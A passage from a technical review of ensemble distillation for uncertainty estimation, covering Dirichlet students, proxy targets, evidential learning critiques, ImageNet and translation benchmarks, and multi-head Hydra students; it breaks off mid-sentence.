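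The better ECE may not come from learning the spread. When Malinin and colleagues added CIFAR-10 photographs to the CIFAR-100 transfer set, the mean-distilled student's ECE fell from 8.2% to 1.9%. That is a retained share of 91%, better than any distribution-distilled student. On TinyImageNet, the same addition had no effect. The temperatures also differed, with the mean-distilled students training at a constant 2.5 and the others finishing at 1.

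A related test measured how well each model's confidence identifies its mistakes. The score is based on a hypothetical expert who corrects the predictions in order, starting with the least confident. It is 0 if this order is no better than random and 100 if every mistake comes first. On CIFAR-100, single networks scored 72.5, the ensemble 75.0, the mean-distilled student 73.1 and the distribution-distilled student 73.7. Mutual information identified mistakes less well than confidence did, which makes sense because a network can also be wrong about an image that is ambiguous.

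### Detecting unfamiliar photographs

The students differed most clearly on photographs from other datasets. The table gives the AUROC for telling each unfamiliar source from the dataset's own test images. LSUN contains scenes such as bedrooms and churches. Where a model provides both total uncertainty and mutual information, the entry is the higher of the two AUROCs. The CIFAR-10 students trained with auxiliary images from CIFAR-100 and all the others with auxiliary images from CIFAR-10, so no student trained on images from the source it had to detect.

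| | Single | Ensemble | Mean | Mean, auxiliary | Distribution | Distribution, auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs LSUN | 91.3 | 94.5 | 89.0 | 88.6 | 92.2 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10 vs TinyImageNet | 88.9 | 91.8 | 86.9 | 86.5 | 88.8 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-100 vs LSUN | 75.6 | 88.4 | 73.8 | 80.6 | 83.8 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR-100 vs TinyImageNet | 70.5 | 81.7 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 77.2 | 80.5 |
| TinyImageNet vs LSUN | 67.5 | 69.7 | 68.7 | 68.8 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
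| TinyImageNet vs CIFAR-100 | 71.7 | 78.8 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 76.7 | 75.3 |

For both CIFAR datasets, the mean-distilled student without auxiliary images was more accurate than an ordinary network but worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-100, distribution distillation kept 64% of the ensemble's gain in detecting LSUN inputs, and 85% with auxiliary images.

Only part of this advantage comes from mutual information. On CIFAR-100 against LSUN, the distribution-distilled student scored 83.8 with mutual information and 80.6 with total uncertainty, which can also be computed from a mean-distilled student. Better average predictions on unfamiliar images therefore account for 6.8 of the 10 points between the two students. Mean distillation also scored 80.6 when auxiliary images were added, so it can evidently transfer more of the ensemble's uncertainty when the transfer set includes inputs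 on which the ensemble is uncertain.

The value of mutual information also depended on the networks. For the VGG-16 ensemble trained on CIFAR-100, it detected TinyImageNet images better than total uncertainty did (81.7 against 76.6). But for a more accurate ensemble of wide residual networks, Malinin and colleagues report 87.0 for total uncertainty and only 81.8 for mutual information, less than the 83.9 of a single network. A student that reproduced this ensemble's disagreement perfectly would have gained nothing by using it for detection, although the disagreement might still help it choose which images to label.

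The method does not need an ensemble of 100 networks. Students distilled from 20 networks did better than students distilled from five, but using more than 20 gave no conclusive gain.

### Mean distillation with better targets

Malinin and colleagues contrasted their poor results for mean distillation with those of Englesson and Azizpour (2019), in *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation*, but the two studies agree about the plain method. Englesson and Azizpour distilled ensembles of up to 15 residual networks at a temperature of 1, without true labels. On CIFAR-10 test images, the students' probabilities were about as good as the ensembles'. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, the students were clearly more confident than the ensembles when they should have been less certain.

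Englesson and Azizpour achieved this improvement by running the ensemble on each cropped or mirrored copy that the student trained on, instead of reusing the ensemble's prediction for the original photograph. This made the student's uncertainty about house numbers noticeably more like the ensemble's. They suggest that the new targets give the student more information about the ensemble. The ensemble's members probably also disagree more about the altered photographs, because they have nearly memorized the originals. Beyer and colleagues later used the same change to raise accuracy.

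Malinin and colleagues, however, used the ensemble's predictions for the unaltered photographs as targets for both kinds of student. Their experiment therefore compares distribution distillation with a weak version of mean distillation. It is unknown how much of the gap would remain with better targets, which might also have improved the distribution-distilled students.

Other differences in setup make the numbers hard to compare. Englesson and Azizpour trained their students for 2,500 epochs, while the VGG-16 students trained for 90 on CIFAR-10 and 200 on the other datasets. Englesson and Azizpour also compared histograms of entropy instead of computing an AUROC, and compared the student only with its ensemble. A student can be more confident than its ensemble and still detect unfamiliar images better than a single network, so their results do not show whether mean distillation helped or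 hurt detection.

They also found that making the student deeper helped more than making the teacher deeper. With an ensemble of 15 networks of 110 layers each on CIFAR-100, a 110-layer student had an NLL of 0.819, and a student 1.5 times as deep had an NLL of 0.786. The ensemble's NLL was 0.743.

### Why the Dirichlet overstates the spread

On unfamiliar photographs, most mean-distilled students were less uncertain than the ensemble, while distribution-distilled students were more uncertain. For the CIFAR-10 ensemble, the distribution-distilled student's total, data and knowledge uncertainty were too high on LSUN and TinyImageNet images. On familiar images, its uncertainties matched the ensemble's well, apart from a longer tail of very uncertain predictions.

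Malinin and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the Dirichlet combined with the form of the loss. The members' predictions may form several clusters or a crescent, which no Dirichlet can match. The loss is very high if the student gives almost no density to a vector that some member predicted, but it rises only slightly if the student puts density where there are no members. The student therefore keeps the loss low by fitting a wide distribution that covers every member and the gaps between them.

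For example, suppose two ensemble members predict (0.45, 0.05, 0.50) and (0.05, 0.45, 0.50). They agree about the third class and disagree about the other two. The best-fitting Dirichlet has parameters of about (1.1, 1.1, 2.7). Because a Dirichlet has a single concentration for the whole vector, it spreads the third probability too, with a standard deviation of 0.2, even though both members gave 0.50.

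The average for that class also shifts from 0.50 to 0.55, because the loss fits the members' average log-probabilities rather than their average probabilities. This may partly explain why the students kept so little of the ensemble's gain in NLL.

The misfit can also understate knowledge uncertainty. For ensemble B, the fitted Dirichlet has too much data uncertainty and too little mutual information. The students overstated both on unfamiliar photographs, but this need not happen with every ensemble. The overstatement did little harm to detection, which depends only on whether unfamiliar inputs rank above familiar ones, but the mutual information may be unreliable as an amount. Malinin and colleagues suggested mixtures of Dirichlets as a better fit. *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) and *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*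 (2025) propose other outputs. Datasets with far more than 200 classes raise further problems for the loss.

Small choices in how the network computes the parameters also limit what it can express. Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, used the same likelihood loss to distill text classifiers built on Mistral 7B, an open-weight language model. One of their teachers ran the model on several differently worded prompts and averaged the answers. The student needed only one run and was 11 to 36 times faster, but an ordinary mean-distilled student gave the same speedup. The output function of the student trained with the likelihood loss also keeps every $\alpha_c$ above 1. With two classes and an even average, its mutual information therefore cannot exceed the 0.193 nats of the (1, 1) distribution, so it cannot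 represent a disagreement as strong as ensemble B's.

### Dirichlet networks trained on labels

Many researchers train networks with Dirichlet outputs directly on labeled data, without an ensemble. This approach, called evidential deep learning, is meant to estimate knowledge uncertainty with a single network. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that a network cannot learn to do this from labels.

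They argue that enough labels make it possible to estimate a probability vector, because labels are draws from that vector. Estimating a Dirichlet in the same way would require draws of probability vectors, which no dataset contains because each input has only one true vector.

A common loss averages the ordinary loss over the probability vectors in the Dirichlet. Because the ordinary loss is convex, the loss at the average vector is never higher than this average, so the network can reduce its loss by concentrating the Dirichlet on one point. In a coin example from Bengs and colleagues, the best Dirichlet under this loss is a spike at 0.7 whether the coin lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses or 7,000 of 10,000. The spike represents complete certainty about the probability of heads in both cases, although there should be much more uncertainty after ten tosses.

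To prevent the collapse, most methods add a penalty with weight λ that pulls the output toward a flat Dirichlet. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out where this leads. For a broad family of such losses, the best possible output is

$$\alpha_c=1+\frac{p(c\mid x)}{\lambda}$$

where $p(c\mid x)$ is the true probability of the class. The size of the training set does not appear. If the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 and λ is 0.01, the network is heading for (71, 31), with a mutual information of about 0.005 nats, and a million further examples would not reduce it. The experimenter's choice of λ determines the reported ignorance. Shen and colleagues confirmed this by training on larger and larger datasets. Test accuracy rose, but the mutual information stayed almost constant.

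They also found errors in two of the proofs by Bengs and colleagues, and one of the theorems does not hold after correction. The formula above still supports a stronger form of the main conclusion, because it shows that the uncertainty does not vanish for any positive λ.

These networks can still detect unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues explain this by showing that some of the losses closely resemble an existing detection method, which trains a score to be low on familiar inputs and high on others. Results from Malinin and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained Dirichlet networks on labels, with a flat Dirichlet as the target for auxiliary images. The network trained on TinyImageNet, with CIFAR-10 as the auxiliary images, detected the very similar CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 100%. On LSUN, its AUROC was at most 63.7%, lower than an ordinary network's. It had apparently learned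 to recognize CIFAR images rather than unfamiliar inputs in general.

### An ensemble as the source of the targets

The central objection does not apply to distribution distillation, because an ensemble of 100 networks supplies 100 probability vectors for every input, the kind of sample that Bengs and colleagues say is missing. If more training data brings the members into agreement, the targets cluster more tightly and the student's mutual information falls. That drop does not depend on a penalty chosen in advance. Shen and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend distillation as the best use of a Dirichlet output. They add that a later, broader impossibility result by Bengs and colleagues also concerns losses computed from labels.

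Their experiments support this on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10. They compared distribution distillation from 100 networks with six methods trained on labels, using mutual information to detect images from four unfamiliar sources. On CIFAR-100, the distilled student had an average AUROC of 75.7, compared with 70.6 for the best label-trained method. On CIFAR-10, the best label-trained method was slightly ahead, 94.3 to 93.3. Good detection is weak evidence that a network's uncertainty measures its lack of knowledge, because a method whose uncertainty has no such meaning can detect unfamiliar images just as well.

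The student still learns only the disagreement of one particular ensemble. If the members differ only in their random starting weights and data order, their disagreement shows how much the predictions depend on those two things, but not how much they would change with a different sample of training data. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) uses this variation between training samples as its standard, comparing a network's uncertainty with the spread of predictions across networks trained on many fresh datasets.

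New datasets are rarely available, so Shen and colleagues approximated them by training each of 100 networks on a random 80% of the data. The knowledge uncertainty predicted by a student distilled from these networks fell toward zero as the dataset grew. The student's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 94.9, the best of all the methods.

Varying the data does not reveal mistakes that all the members share. *Position* demonstrates this with an ensemble fitted to a curve that oscillates rapidly on one side. The training penalty that keeps the networks smooth made all of them miss the oscillations in the same way. Because their predictions agreed, knowledge uncertainty was low where they were least accurate, and the errors were included in the ensemble's estimate of data noise, although the data had almost none. A student that copied this ensemble perfectly would give the same misleading uncertainty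 estimates.

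## Distribution distillation on ImageNet and machine translation

Malinin and colleagues trained their Dirichlet students on tasks with at most 200 classes. ImageNet has 1,000, and a translation model predicts each word piece from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. In *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021) found that training with the Dirichlet likelihood did not begin to converge on tasks this large. They traced the failure to the loss's gradients and replaced both the target and the loss.

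### Gradients from unlikely classes

The derivative of the likelihood loss with respect to the student's logit for class k is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial z_k}=\alpha_k\Bigl[\psi(\alpha_k)-\psi(\alpha_0)-\frac1M\sum_m\ln\pi_k^{(m)}\Bigr]$$

The members' log-probabilities are largest in magnitude for the least likely classes. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, and every member gives the correct class a probability of 0.9999 and divides the rest equally among the others. An untrained student starts with every $\alpha_k$ equal to 1. The gradient is then −7.5 for the correct class and +8.6 for each of the other 999. Together, the gradients for those 999 classes are more than 1,000 times as large as the gradient for the correct class.

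In mean distillation, the gradient for each class is the student's probability minus the ensemble's. This is −0.999 for the correct class and about 0.001 for each of the others, so the correct class's gradient is as large in magnitude as all the others combined.

Ryabinin and colleagues summarize this balance in a ratio, where class 1 is the likely class and K is the number of classes:

$$\rho=\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\left|\partial\mathcal L/\partial z_1\right|}{\sum_{k=2}^{K}\left|\partial\mathcal L/\partial z_k\right|}$$

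Their formulas give the following values at the start of training. The last column is for the loss they eventually adopted, with a target whose parameters sum to 100,000.

| Classes | Mean distillation | Dirichlet likelihood | Reverse KL to a Dirichlet target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.033 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.0009 | 1.63 |
| 40,000 | 1.00 | 0.00003 | 1.31 |

With the likelihood loss, most of the training effort therefore goes into fitting tiny differences in the probabilities that members give to irrelevant classes, such as 10⁻⁶ versus 10⁻⁷. The student learns about the likely classes only after it has fitted these differences almost perfectly.

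The loss also produces very large gradients when the student is confidently wrong. With 1,000 classes and student parameters that sum to 90,000, with nearly all of that total on one wrong class, the gradient is about 1.4 million for that class and 1.5 for the correct one.

### The proxy Dirichlet

The new target is a single Dirichlet distribution, computed from the members' predictions separately for each input. It has the same mean as the ensemble, $\bar p_k$, and its parameters add up to a precision of

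$$\tilde\beta_0=\frac{K-1}{2\sum_k\bar p_k\bigl(\ln\bar p_k-\frac1M\sum_m\ln\pi_k^{(m)}\bigr)}$$

The sum in the denominator is the average KL divergence from the ensemble's mean to its members, known as reverse mutual information. (Ordinary mutual information averages the divergences from the members to the mean.) For a Dirichlet with high precision $\beta_0$, the average divergence from its mean to a random draw is about $(K-1)/(2\beta_0)$. Setting this equal to the ensemble's value and solving for $\beta_0$ gives the formula, so the precision is lower when the members disagree more.

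For example, the two members of ensemble B from the introduction predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and the average log-probability is −1.204 for each class. The denominator is 2 × (−0.693 + 1.204) = 1.022, so the precision is 1 ÷ 1.022 = 0.98. Half of this goes to each class, so the proxy is (0.49, 0.49), with a mutual information of 0.31 nats. This is closer to the ensemble's 0.368 nats than the maximum-likelihood Dirichlet's 0.26 nats.

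The proxy also keeps the ensemble's mean exactly, which the likelihood fit did not always do. Like any Dirichlet, though, the proxy has only one parameter for the spread.

Ryabinin and colleagues then add 1 to every parameter of the target and the student, because the loss behaves erratically when parameters fall below 1. For ensemble B, the target becomes (1.49, 1.49), and its mutual information falls to 0.14 nats. The effect grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes and a reverse mutual information of 0.5 nats, the precision before the addition is 999, so the added ones make up half of the final total. A student that learns such a target understates the disagreement unless the ones are subtracted after training.

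### Why the divergence is reversed

The forward divergence, KL(target ‖ student), has the same fault as the likelihood. In the example with 1,000 classes, ρ is 0.00007, which is worse than for the likelihood. An unlikely class has a target parameter of about 0.01, and its gradient contains ψ(0.01), which is about −100.

The reverse divergence, KL(student ‖ target), averages over the student's distribution instead. Apart from a constant and division by the precision, it equals

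$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\text{student}}\Bigl[-\sum_k\bar p_k\ln\pi_k\Bigr]+\frac{1}{\tilde\beta_0}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\text{student}\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\bigr)$$

The first term weights each class by the ensemble's average probability, so a class with a probability of 10⁻⁷ hardly matters. It is never smaller than the cross-entropy that mean distillation uses, and it trains the student in much the same way. The second term pulls the student toward a flat Dirichlet, more strongly where the members disagree more.

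This loss closely resembles the evidential losses from the previous section, whose best output was $\alpha_c=1+p(c\mid x)/\lambda$. Here the best output is $1+\bar p_c\tilde\beta_0$, so $1/\tilde\beta_0$ takes the place of λ. The experimenter chose λ in advance for all inputs, while the precision $\tilde\beta_0$ comes from the members' disagreement on each input.

### Ten ResNet-50s on ImageNet

Ryabinin and colleagues distilled an ensemble of ten ResNet-50s and tested the students on ordinary ImageNet photographs and three other sets drawn from the same classes. ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs, ImageNet-R artistic renditions such as paintings, and ImageNet-A natural photographs that mislead classifiers. Retained shares are in parentheses.

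| | Single network | Ensemble | Mean distillation | Distribution distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: accuracy | 75.9% | 79.0% | 77.0% (35%) | 77.1% (39%) |
| ImageNet-C: accuracy | 39.1% | 43.5% | 40.6% (34%) | 40.6% (34%) |
| ImageNet-R: accuracy | 35.0% | 38.8% | 37.0% (53%) | 36.9% (50%) |
| ImageNet: ECE | 4.8% | 2.3% | 1.6% (128%) | 1.6% (128%) |
| ImageNet-C: ECE | 11.3% | 4.5% | 5.8% (81%) | 4.7% (97%) |
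| ImageNet-R: ECE | 21.3% | 9.8% | 15.8% (48%) | 12.1% (80%) |
| ImageNet-A: ECE | 51.1% | 42.0% | 46.8% (47%) | 42.9% (90%) |

The new loss works, since the distribution-distilled student is as accurate as the mean-distilled one. But both students keep little more than a third of the ensemble's gain on ordinary photographs. Short training may be part of the reason. The members trained for 90 epochs, and if the students did too, they had far fewer than the thousands of epochs that Beyer and colleagues found useful. On ImageNet-A, every model is right less than 5% of the time, and the ensemble (3.9%) does slightly worse than a single network (4.4%).

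On ordinary photographs, both students are better calibrated than the ensemble, but they may not have learned better probabilities. Averaging lowers confidence and raises accuracy, so an ensemble can end up underconfident. A student that copies the ensemble's confidence but is two points less accurate would then be better calibrated by accident.

On ordinary photographs, the two students are equally well calibrated, and both are better calibrated than the ensemble. This advantage disappears on altered images. On ImageNet-R, the ensemble's ECE is 9.8%, compared with 12.1% for the distribution-distilled student and 15.8% for the mean-distilled student.

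### Detecting unfamiliar images

The same study measured how well each model's uncertainty separates ordinary ImageNet photographs from the altered sets and from ImageNet-O, which contains only classes not in ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC in percent for total and knowledge uncertainty.

| | Single: total | Ensemble: total | Ensemble: knowledge | Mean: total | Distribution: total | Distribution: knowledge |
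|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 50.7 | 54.6 | 61.2 | 48.8 | 52.1 | 53.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 85.8 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 86.8 | 84.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 79.9 | 82.0 | 78.1 | 80.8 | 80.2 | 77.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 83.0 | 86.1 | 84.4 | 83.9 | 83.7 | 81.9 |

The largest loss is on ImageNet-O, where a single network is at chance. The ensemble's knowledge uncertainty raises the AUROC to 61.2, but the student reaches 53.2, so it keeps 24% of the gain.

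The two versions of the paper differ on where the rest of the advantage was lost. In the conference version, the proxy targets score 56.2, so the Dirichlet lost almost half of the advantage before any training. The first version used reverse mutual information and reported 62.7 for the ensemble, 62.9 for the proxy and 53.2 for the student, which would mean that the whole loss occurred in training. The student trained only on ImageNet's training photographs, although adding unfamiliar images to the transfer set had often helped in the smaller experiments of Malinin and colleagues.

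Distribution distillation did not improve detection on the three altered sets. The ensemble's total uncertainty was the best score on each set, and the mean-distilled student came closer to it than the distribution-distilled student did. The distribution-distilled student's knowledge uncertainty did worse than an ordinary single network.

### Translation and speech

A translation model predicts one token at a time, so the student has to output a Dirichlet distribution over the whole vocabulary at every step. Ryabinin and colleagues distilled an ensemble of ten large English-to-German networks with a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens. A single network had a BLEU score of 28.8 and the ensemble 30.1. Mean distillation reached 29.4 and distribution distillation 29.5, which are 46% and 54% of the ensemble's gain over a single network.

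Both students predicted human translations less well than a single network did, with an NLL of 1.52 against 1.46 for the single network and 1.33 for the ensemble. This was because the students had trained only on the ensemble's translations, which are more uniform than human writing. On the ensemble's own translations, both students did better than a single network (0.40 against 0.42).

The detection tests used ordinary English sentences as familiar inputs. The unfamiliar inputs were English sentences with shuffled tokens, transcripts of English speech, and German and French sentences.

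| | Single: total | Ensemble: total | Ensemble: knowledge | Mean: total | Distribution: total | Distribution: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 80.7 | 83.7 | 97.4 | 79.5 | 78.3 | 97.1 |
| Speech | 73.7 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 75.9 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| German | 32.8 | 39.5 | 82.4 | 35.4 | 38.3 | 70.9 |
| French | 27.1 | 25.0 | 73.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 60.1 |

In machine translation, disagreement between ensemble members is very useful for detecting unfamiliar input. Total uncertainty does much worse than chance on German and French input because the models are more confident than on English. Xia and Bouganis (2022) note in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that translation models sometimes copy such input instead of translating it, and are pathologically overconfident when they do. A student distilled only from the ensemble's mean prediction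 would rate French sentences as especially trustworthy. The members' disagreement still reveals the problem, and a distribution-distilled student keeps much of this signal. It retains 98% of the ensemble's gain over a single network's total uncertainty on shuffled sentences, 77% on German and 71% on French.

Distribution distillation did less well on speech recognition, where its student had a word error rate of 7.1%, against 6.2% for the mean-distilled student, 6.1% for a single network and 4.2% for the ensemble of six networks. The distribution-distilled student still kept two thirds of the ensemble's gain in NLL (0.35 for a single network, 0.25 for the student, 0.20 for the ensemble).

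The ensemble's mutual information detected recordings of meetings with an AUROC of 94.9%. The student's had an AUROC of exactly 50.0% on these recordings and on the two other unfamiliar sources. Two related measures of the student's disagreement reached 75.2% and 76.8% on the meetings, so the 50.0% looks like a numerical failure. Ryabinin and colleagues suspect that the student needed longer training and less regularization. They also note that speech models make extremely sharp predictions, which cause numerical problems for the proxy.

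### What the disagreement was worth

Losing the disagreement matters only if it carries information that a good single network lacks. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argue that it mostly does not. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction as $U(p)=1-\sum_y p(y)^2$, which splits an ensemble's uncertainty much as entropy does:

$$U(\bar p)=\mathrm{Var}+\frac1M\sum_m U(p_m)$$

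Var is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. For ensemble B, the total uncertainty of 0.5 consists of a variance of 0.32 and an average member uncertainty of 0.18.

Ensemble members disagree more on images from a shifted source, but each member is also less certain about those images. Abe and colleagues therefore compared shifted and unshifted images with the same average member uncertainty, using ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The extra disagreement on shifted images almost vanished, and in every case the remaining difference was at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. So disagreement adds very little to the individual networks' uncertainty as a way to detect the shift.

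All the shifted sets in that study contained the same classes as the training data. Xia and Bouganis tested an ensemble of five ResNet-50s, trained on 200 ImageNet classes, on images of unfamiliar classes. Averaged over nine sources of such images, the AUROC was 86.0% for a single network's entropy, 88.2% for the ensemble's total uncertainty and 83.5% for its mutual information. The average entropy of the members reached 88.1%. The ensemble therefore detected unfamiliar images better than a single network mainly because averaging reduced the effect of its members' separate errors.

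They say mutual information is weak because members can disagree strongly only when each is confident. On most unfamiliar images every member is uncertain, so the members have little room to disagree. The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information did best. The dataset's makers had selected images on which a trained ResNet was confident.

This fits the results of Ryabinin and colleagues well. Disagreement helped on ImageNet-O and on untranslated German and French, where single networks remain confident, but added nothing on corrupted photographs and paintings, where they already become uncertain. The lost information therefore matters little on average but a lot for catching confident mistakes, which are also the hardest to catch by other means.

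The best detector in the same comparison, at 90.2%, was the members' average energy, $-\log\sum_k e^{v_k}$, where $v_k$ are a member's logits. A mean-distilled student does not reliably reproduce this score either, because adding a constant to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities the student is trained to match.

### A larger network instead of an ensemble

Abe and colleagues also argue that one larger network gives the same benefits as an ensemble. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with a single ResNet-18 four times as wide. The two performed equally well on CIFAR-10 and on a newer test set collected in the same way. They also tended to improve on one ordinary ResNet-18 on the same images. Their per-image reductions in the squared error of its probabilities had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer set.

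Part of this correlation is built in, because both improvements start from the same network and both can improve on any image it happened to get wrong. The control is more convincing, because the wide network's improvements were about as similar to the ensemble's as those of a second, equally good ensemble would be.

They also plotted performance on shifted data against performance on familiar data for 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. Ensembles fell on the same trend lines as single networks in accuracy, NLL and a measure of calibration. An ensemble is more robust than its members, but no more robust than a single network that performs equally well on familiar data.

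The wide network is roughly four times the size of the ensemble it matches, because quadrupling the width of a convolutional network multiplies its weights by about 16. Abe and colleagues concede that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always easy, and they still recommend ensembling as a dependable way to improve performance.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, supply a theory for these findings. They study linear models on fixed random features, with more features than training examples. Without regularization, the average of infinitely many such models is the same function as one infinitely wide model. The variance among the members at an input is then the expected squared difference between a finite model and the infinitely wide one. It measures how much the prediction would change with more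 capacity, which is not generally the same as how much it would change with more data.

The theory may not carry over to networks that learn their features. Allen-Zhu and Li found that fixed-feature models did better when trained together as one large model, but that real networks trained this way performed much worse than an ensemble. However, Dern and colleagues saw a similar but weaker pattern in small neural networks trained on house prices.

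The strongest evidence against replacing ensembles with larger networks comes from language models trained on limited data. Kim and colleagues, whose ensembles had a limiting loss of 3.34, also trained single models of increasing size on the same text, tuning the regularization for each size. The single-model loss approached 3.43 when extrapolated to infinite size, and an ensemble of three of their small models had a lower loss than that. Tuning the training settings for the ensemble, with more epochs and weaker regularization for each member, lowered the ensemble's limiting loss to 3.27.

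Even the small distilled student had a loss of 3.36, lower than the extrapolated limit for a single network of any size trained directly on the same text. Making a network larger was evidently not enough to learn what the ensemble had learned. The experiment measured only loss and benchmark accuracy, not knowledge uncertainty.

The benefit of ensembling also varies by field. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that ensembles of graph neural networks assign less than 1% more likelihood to test points than a single network, compared with roughly 20% in standard vision benchmarks. Ten members did no better than five, and the gains were just as small on shifted data, so a student distilled from such an ensemble has very little improvement to retain.

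In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still call deep ensembles the gold standard, but they cite Abe and colleagues as a caution. They also cite Kirsch's 2025 finding that an ensemble of large models can behave like one with far fewer independent members, which would leave less disagreement to distill.

In *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, Xia and Bouganis (2023) scaled up two families of ImageNet classifiers and also formed ensembles by pairing each network with a second one of the same design. Adding the second network reliably improved detection of unfamiliar images, while scaling up did not always help and sometimes made detection worse.

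They also reduced computation without distillation. Their system runs the second network only when the first one's uncertainty is close to the threshold for rejecting a prediction, which happens about a fifth of the time. With ResNet-50s and a tolerated error rate of 5% on accepted predictions, a single network could accept 54.2% of images, both networks together 57.5%, and this cascade 57.0%. The cascade kept 85% of the gain from the second network and used 20% more computation than a single network. Unlike a student, it can still use both networks on the inputs where their disagreement could change the decision.

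## Students with a separate output for each ensemble member

A Dirichlet student has only one number per input to describe how far the members' predictions spread. The student can instead have several outputs, each trained to copy one member. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* calls this one-to-one distillation. The outputs form a small ensemble, so the formulas for total, data and knowledge uncertainty apply to them unchanged. They can also form the clusters and crescents that a Dirichlet cannot match. However, each additional output makes the student larger or slower. Sharing more of the network between the outputs reduces the added size and computation but may make the outputs too similar.

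### One body and fifty heads

Tran, Veeling and colleagues (2020), in *Hydra*, divide the student into a body and heads. The body consists of the early layers and runs once per input. Each of the M heads takes the body's result and computes its own logits. If $q_m$ is the output of head m and $p_m$ the prediction of member m, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\frac1M\sum_m\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,q_m)$$

For a student with a single output q, as in the introduction, the same loss can never fall below the members' mutual information I. It can reach zero if the student has a separate output for each member, but only when every head matches its member exactly.

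Tran and colleagues train the student in two phases. In the first, the student has one head and learns the ensemble's average by mean distillation. In the second, they add M − 1 copies of this head and train each head to match a different member. Without this procedure, training sometimes failed to converge. At the start of the second phase, all the heads give the same output q, so the loss is $I+\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$. If the first phase went well, almost all of this loss is I, and the heads can reduce that part only by learning how the members differ.

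The two ensembles were 50 small, fully connected networks for MNIST and 50 ResNet-20s for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, each head was a copy of the network's last residual block. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 test images.

| | Accuracy | NLL | Average mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 92.26% | 0.239 | 0.1055 |
| Mean distillation | 89.33% | 0.360 | none |
| Dirichlet student | 87.31% | 0.439 | 0.0280 |
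| Hydra | 89.92% | 0.318 | 0.0074 |

Hydra had the best accuracy and NLL of the students, but its heads made nearly identical predictions. Its average mutual information was 7% of the ensemble's, while the Dirichlet student's was 27%. Tran and colleagues give no score for a single ordinary network, so we can't calculate how much of the ensemble's gain over one each student retained.

They also compared each student's mutual information with the ensemble's and averaged the absolute difference over the images. Lower is better.

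| | Dirichlet student | Hydra |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.088 | 0.098 |
| CIFAR-10, translated | 0.133 | 0.165 |
| CIFAR-10, skewed | 0.088 | 0.094 |
| House numbers (CIFAR-10 networks) | 0.392 | 0.361 |
| MNIST, shifted | 0.194 | 0.155 |
| MNIST, rotated | 0.294 | 0.053 |
| Clothing (MNIST networks) | 0.164 | 0.272 |

The Dirichlet student came closer to the ensemble in four of the seven tests. Most of the differences between the two students are small compared with the variation between the three runs, though Hydra's advantage on rotated digits is clear. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, Hydra's average difference of 0.098 nearly equals the gap between the two averages in the previous table (0.1055 − 0.0074), which is possible only if Hydra understated the disagreement on nearly every image.

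The table leaves out ordinary MNIST digits because the published figures for them contradict each other. The average mutual information is given as 0.1158 for the Dirichlet student and 0.00001 for the ensemble, so the average absolute difference must be at least 0.1158, but it is given elsewhere as 0.000026. The ensemble's value also looks too low. If half of the 50 networks confidently chose a different label from the other half on just one of the 10,000 test digits, that digit alone would raise the average by 0.00007. The NLL figures for MNIST don't have this problem. Hydra's NLL is 0.0465, which is better than mean distillation's 0.0497 but worse than the ensemble's 0.0439.

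Hydra might still rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones, but Tran and colleagues do not report an AUROC.

Separate heads also work when the output is a number, where a Dirichlet can't be used. Suppose one member confidently predicts a value near 10 and another confidently predicts one near 20. A student that outputs a single bell curve has to center it near 15, where both members assign little probability, while a student with two heads can keep both peaks. Hydra had a lower NLL than mean distillation on eight of nine small regression datasets.

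### Keeping the heads apart

Ferianc and Rodrigues (2022), in *Simple Regularisation for Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation*, tested Hydra again with ensembles of 20 networks. They gave the student all its heads from the start and trained it in a single session. The matching loss alone did not make the heads differ, so they added a penalty on heads with similar weights:

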